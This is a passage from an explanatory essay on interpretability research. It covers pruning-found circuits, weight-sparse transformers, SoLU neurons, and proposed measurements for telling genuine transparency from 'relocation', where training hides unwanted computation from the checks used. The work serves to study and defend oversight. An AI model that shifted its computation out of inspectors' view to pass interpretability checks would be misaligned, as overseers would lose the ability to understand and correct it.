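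Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model on sentences whose two names had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Only the first method also works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on them.

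Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each list of activations to a fixed overall size. Pruning makes the activations smaller and normalisation magnifies whatever is left, so a component with a minor role in the full model can determine the answer in the pruned one. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Keeping them helped with same-gender sentences in one model but made the results worse in another. A commenter suggested that pruning can also remove a set of components whose effects cancel each other, and recommended removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead.

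This is Goodharting by a search for explanations, not relocation, because the model's weights stayed frozen. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros because that gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful.

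Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one non-zero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They accepted the rule only if keeping the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

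The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose rule worked reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, and the sparse one does clearly better. But most of the non-zero weights in both sparse models still have no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule wouldn't explain what a weight contributes. The dense models seem far more readable in the first column than in the test on new text.

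### Readable neurons and features in small activations

An earlier experiment changed how neurons interact instead of removing their connections. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, were trying to reduce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping groups. Many neurons then respond to several unrelated things. At Anthropic, they replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with

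SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. A feature that relies on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

With this change alone, neurons seemed much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding an extra layer normalisation after the new function. The resulting models matched ordinary ones to within about 5% in effective size.

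Some of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new function raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the old activation function scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the benefit came from the normalisation.

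The recovered performance is also evidence that the hidden features persisted. Normalisation gives the same result for (0.02, 0, 0.01, 0) as for (2, 0, 1, 0), so it can restore a spread-out feature that the activation function has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was using small activations in this way. The ratings had not covered those activations.

The researchers compared weaker activations before and after the normalisation. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which, though they saw a similar pattern in other neurons.

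If this reading is right, the network became easier to understand where people inspected it, while other features became harder to find. That resembles relocation, although the training included no check. Elhage and colleagues still considered this an improvement, because they understood more features than before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things otherwise. This is a particular concern once researchers optimise for clear strong activations.

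Ordinary neurons may also have been more useful than researchers thought in 2022. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Measurements that would separate transparency from relocation

Four measurements would help to show whether training had made a network more transparent or had moved its unwanted computation out of view.

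| Measurement | Expected if the network is more transparent | Expected if computation has relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Checks withheld from training | They improve too | Only the check used in training improves |
| Ablating everything the explanation omits | Behaviour hardly changes | Behaviour changes |
| Behaviour outside the specification | The explanation predicts it | The explanation fails to predict it |
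| Explanation size at equal capability | A complete explanation is shorter | Only the inspected part is simpler |

Both experiments partly measured interpretability with checks withheld from training. Gao and colleagues trained for sparse weights, not small circuits, and then read some of the circuits by hand. But circuit size also influenced their training setup. For example, they kept a bug in their schedule because fixing it made predictions and interpretability slightly worse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's later test is a more independent check. Elhage and colleagues' blinded ratings played no part in training, but they covered only strong activations.

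One way to test an explanation of a network is to ablate everything the explanation omits. Gao and colleagues did this by setting everything outside a circuit to its average, though they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the harder standard of causal scrubbing. Drori's nonsense circuit shows why passing such a test is weak evidence when a search has selected the circuit to pass. Strict interchange intervention training raises the same concern, since it trains the network to pass. Elhage and colleagues only compared models trained with and without the extra normalisation, and did not remove the small activations from a trained model.

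**Behaviour outside the specification.** Gao and colleagues tested whether the bracket circuit, which estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, predicted the full model's behaviour on unusual inputs. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did start to close nested lists incorrectly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as expected from the circuit. The long lists caused errors in dense models of similar capability too. These results are good evidence for that circuit because the predictions could easily have failed. Drori's same-gender sentences are a similar test, which many circuits failed. Elhage and colleagues did not test whether their readings of neurons predicted behaviour on unusual inputs.

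The 16-fold reduction in circuit size compares the size of explanations at equal capability, since the models had the same loss, but they did not have the same computing budget. A dense model given as much computation as the sparse one would be far more capable, and nobody knows how large a readable model of that capability would need to be. Elhage and colleagues matched performance closely, but they counted readable neurons and did not measure the size of an explanation.

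Researchers could make all four measurements on networks trained under a formal check. MNIST at ε = 0.1 would be a practical place to start, because certified and ordinary networks are almost equally accurate there. Researchers could train two networks of the same architecture, one on the bound and one without it, and ask people who don't know which is which to try to explain both.
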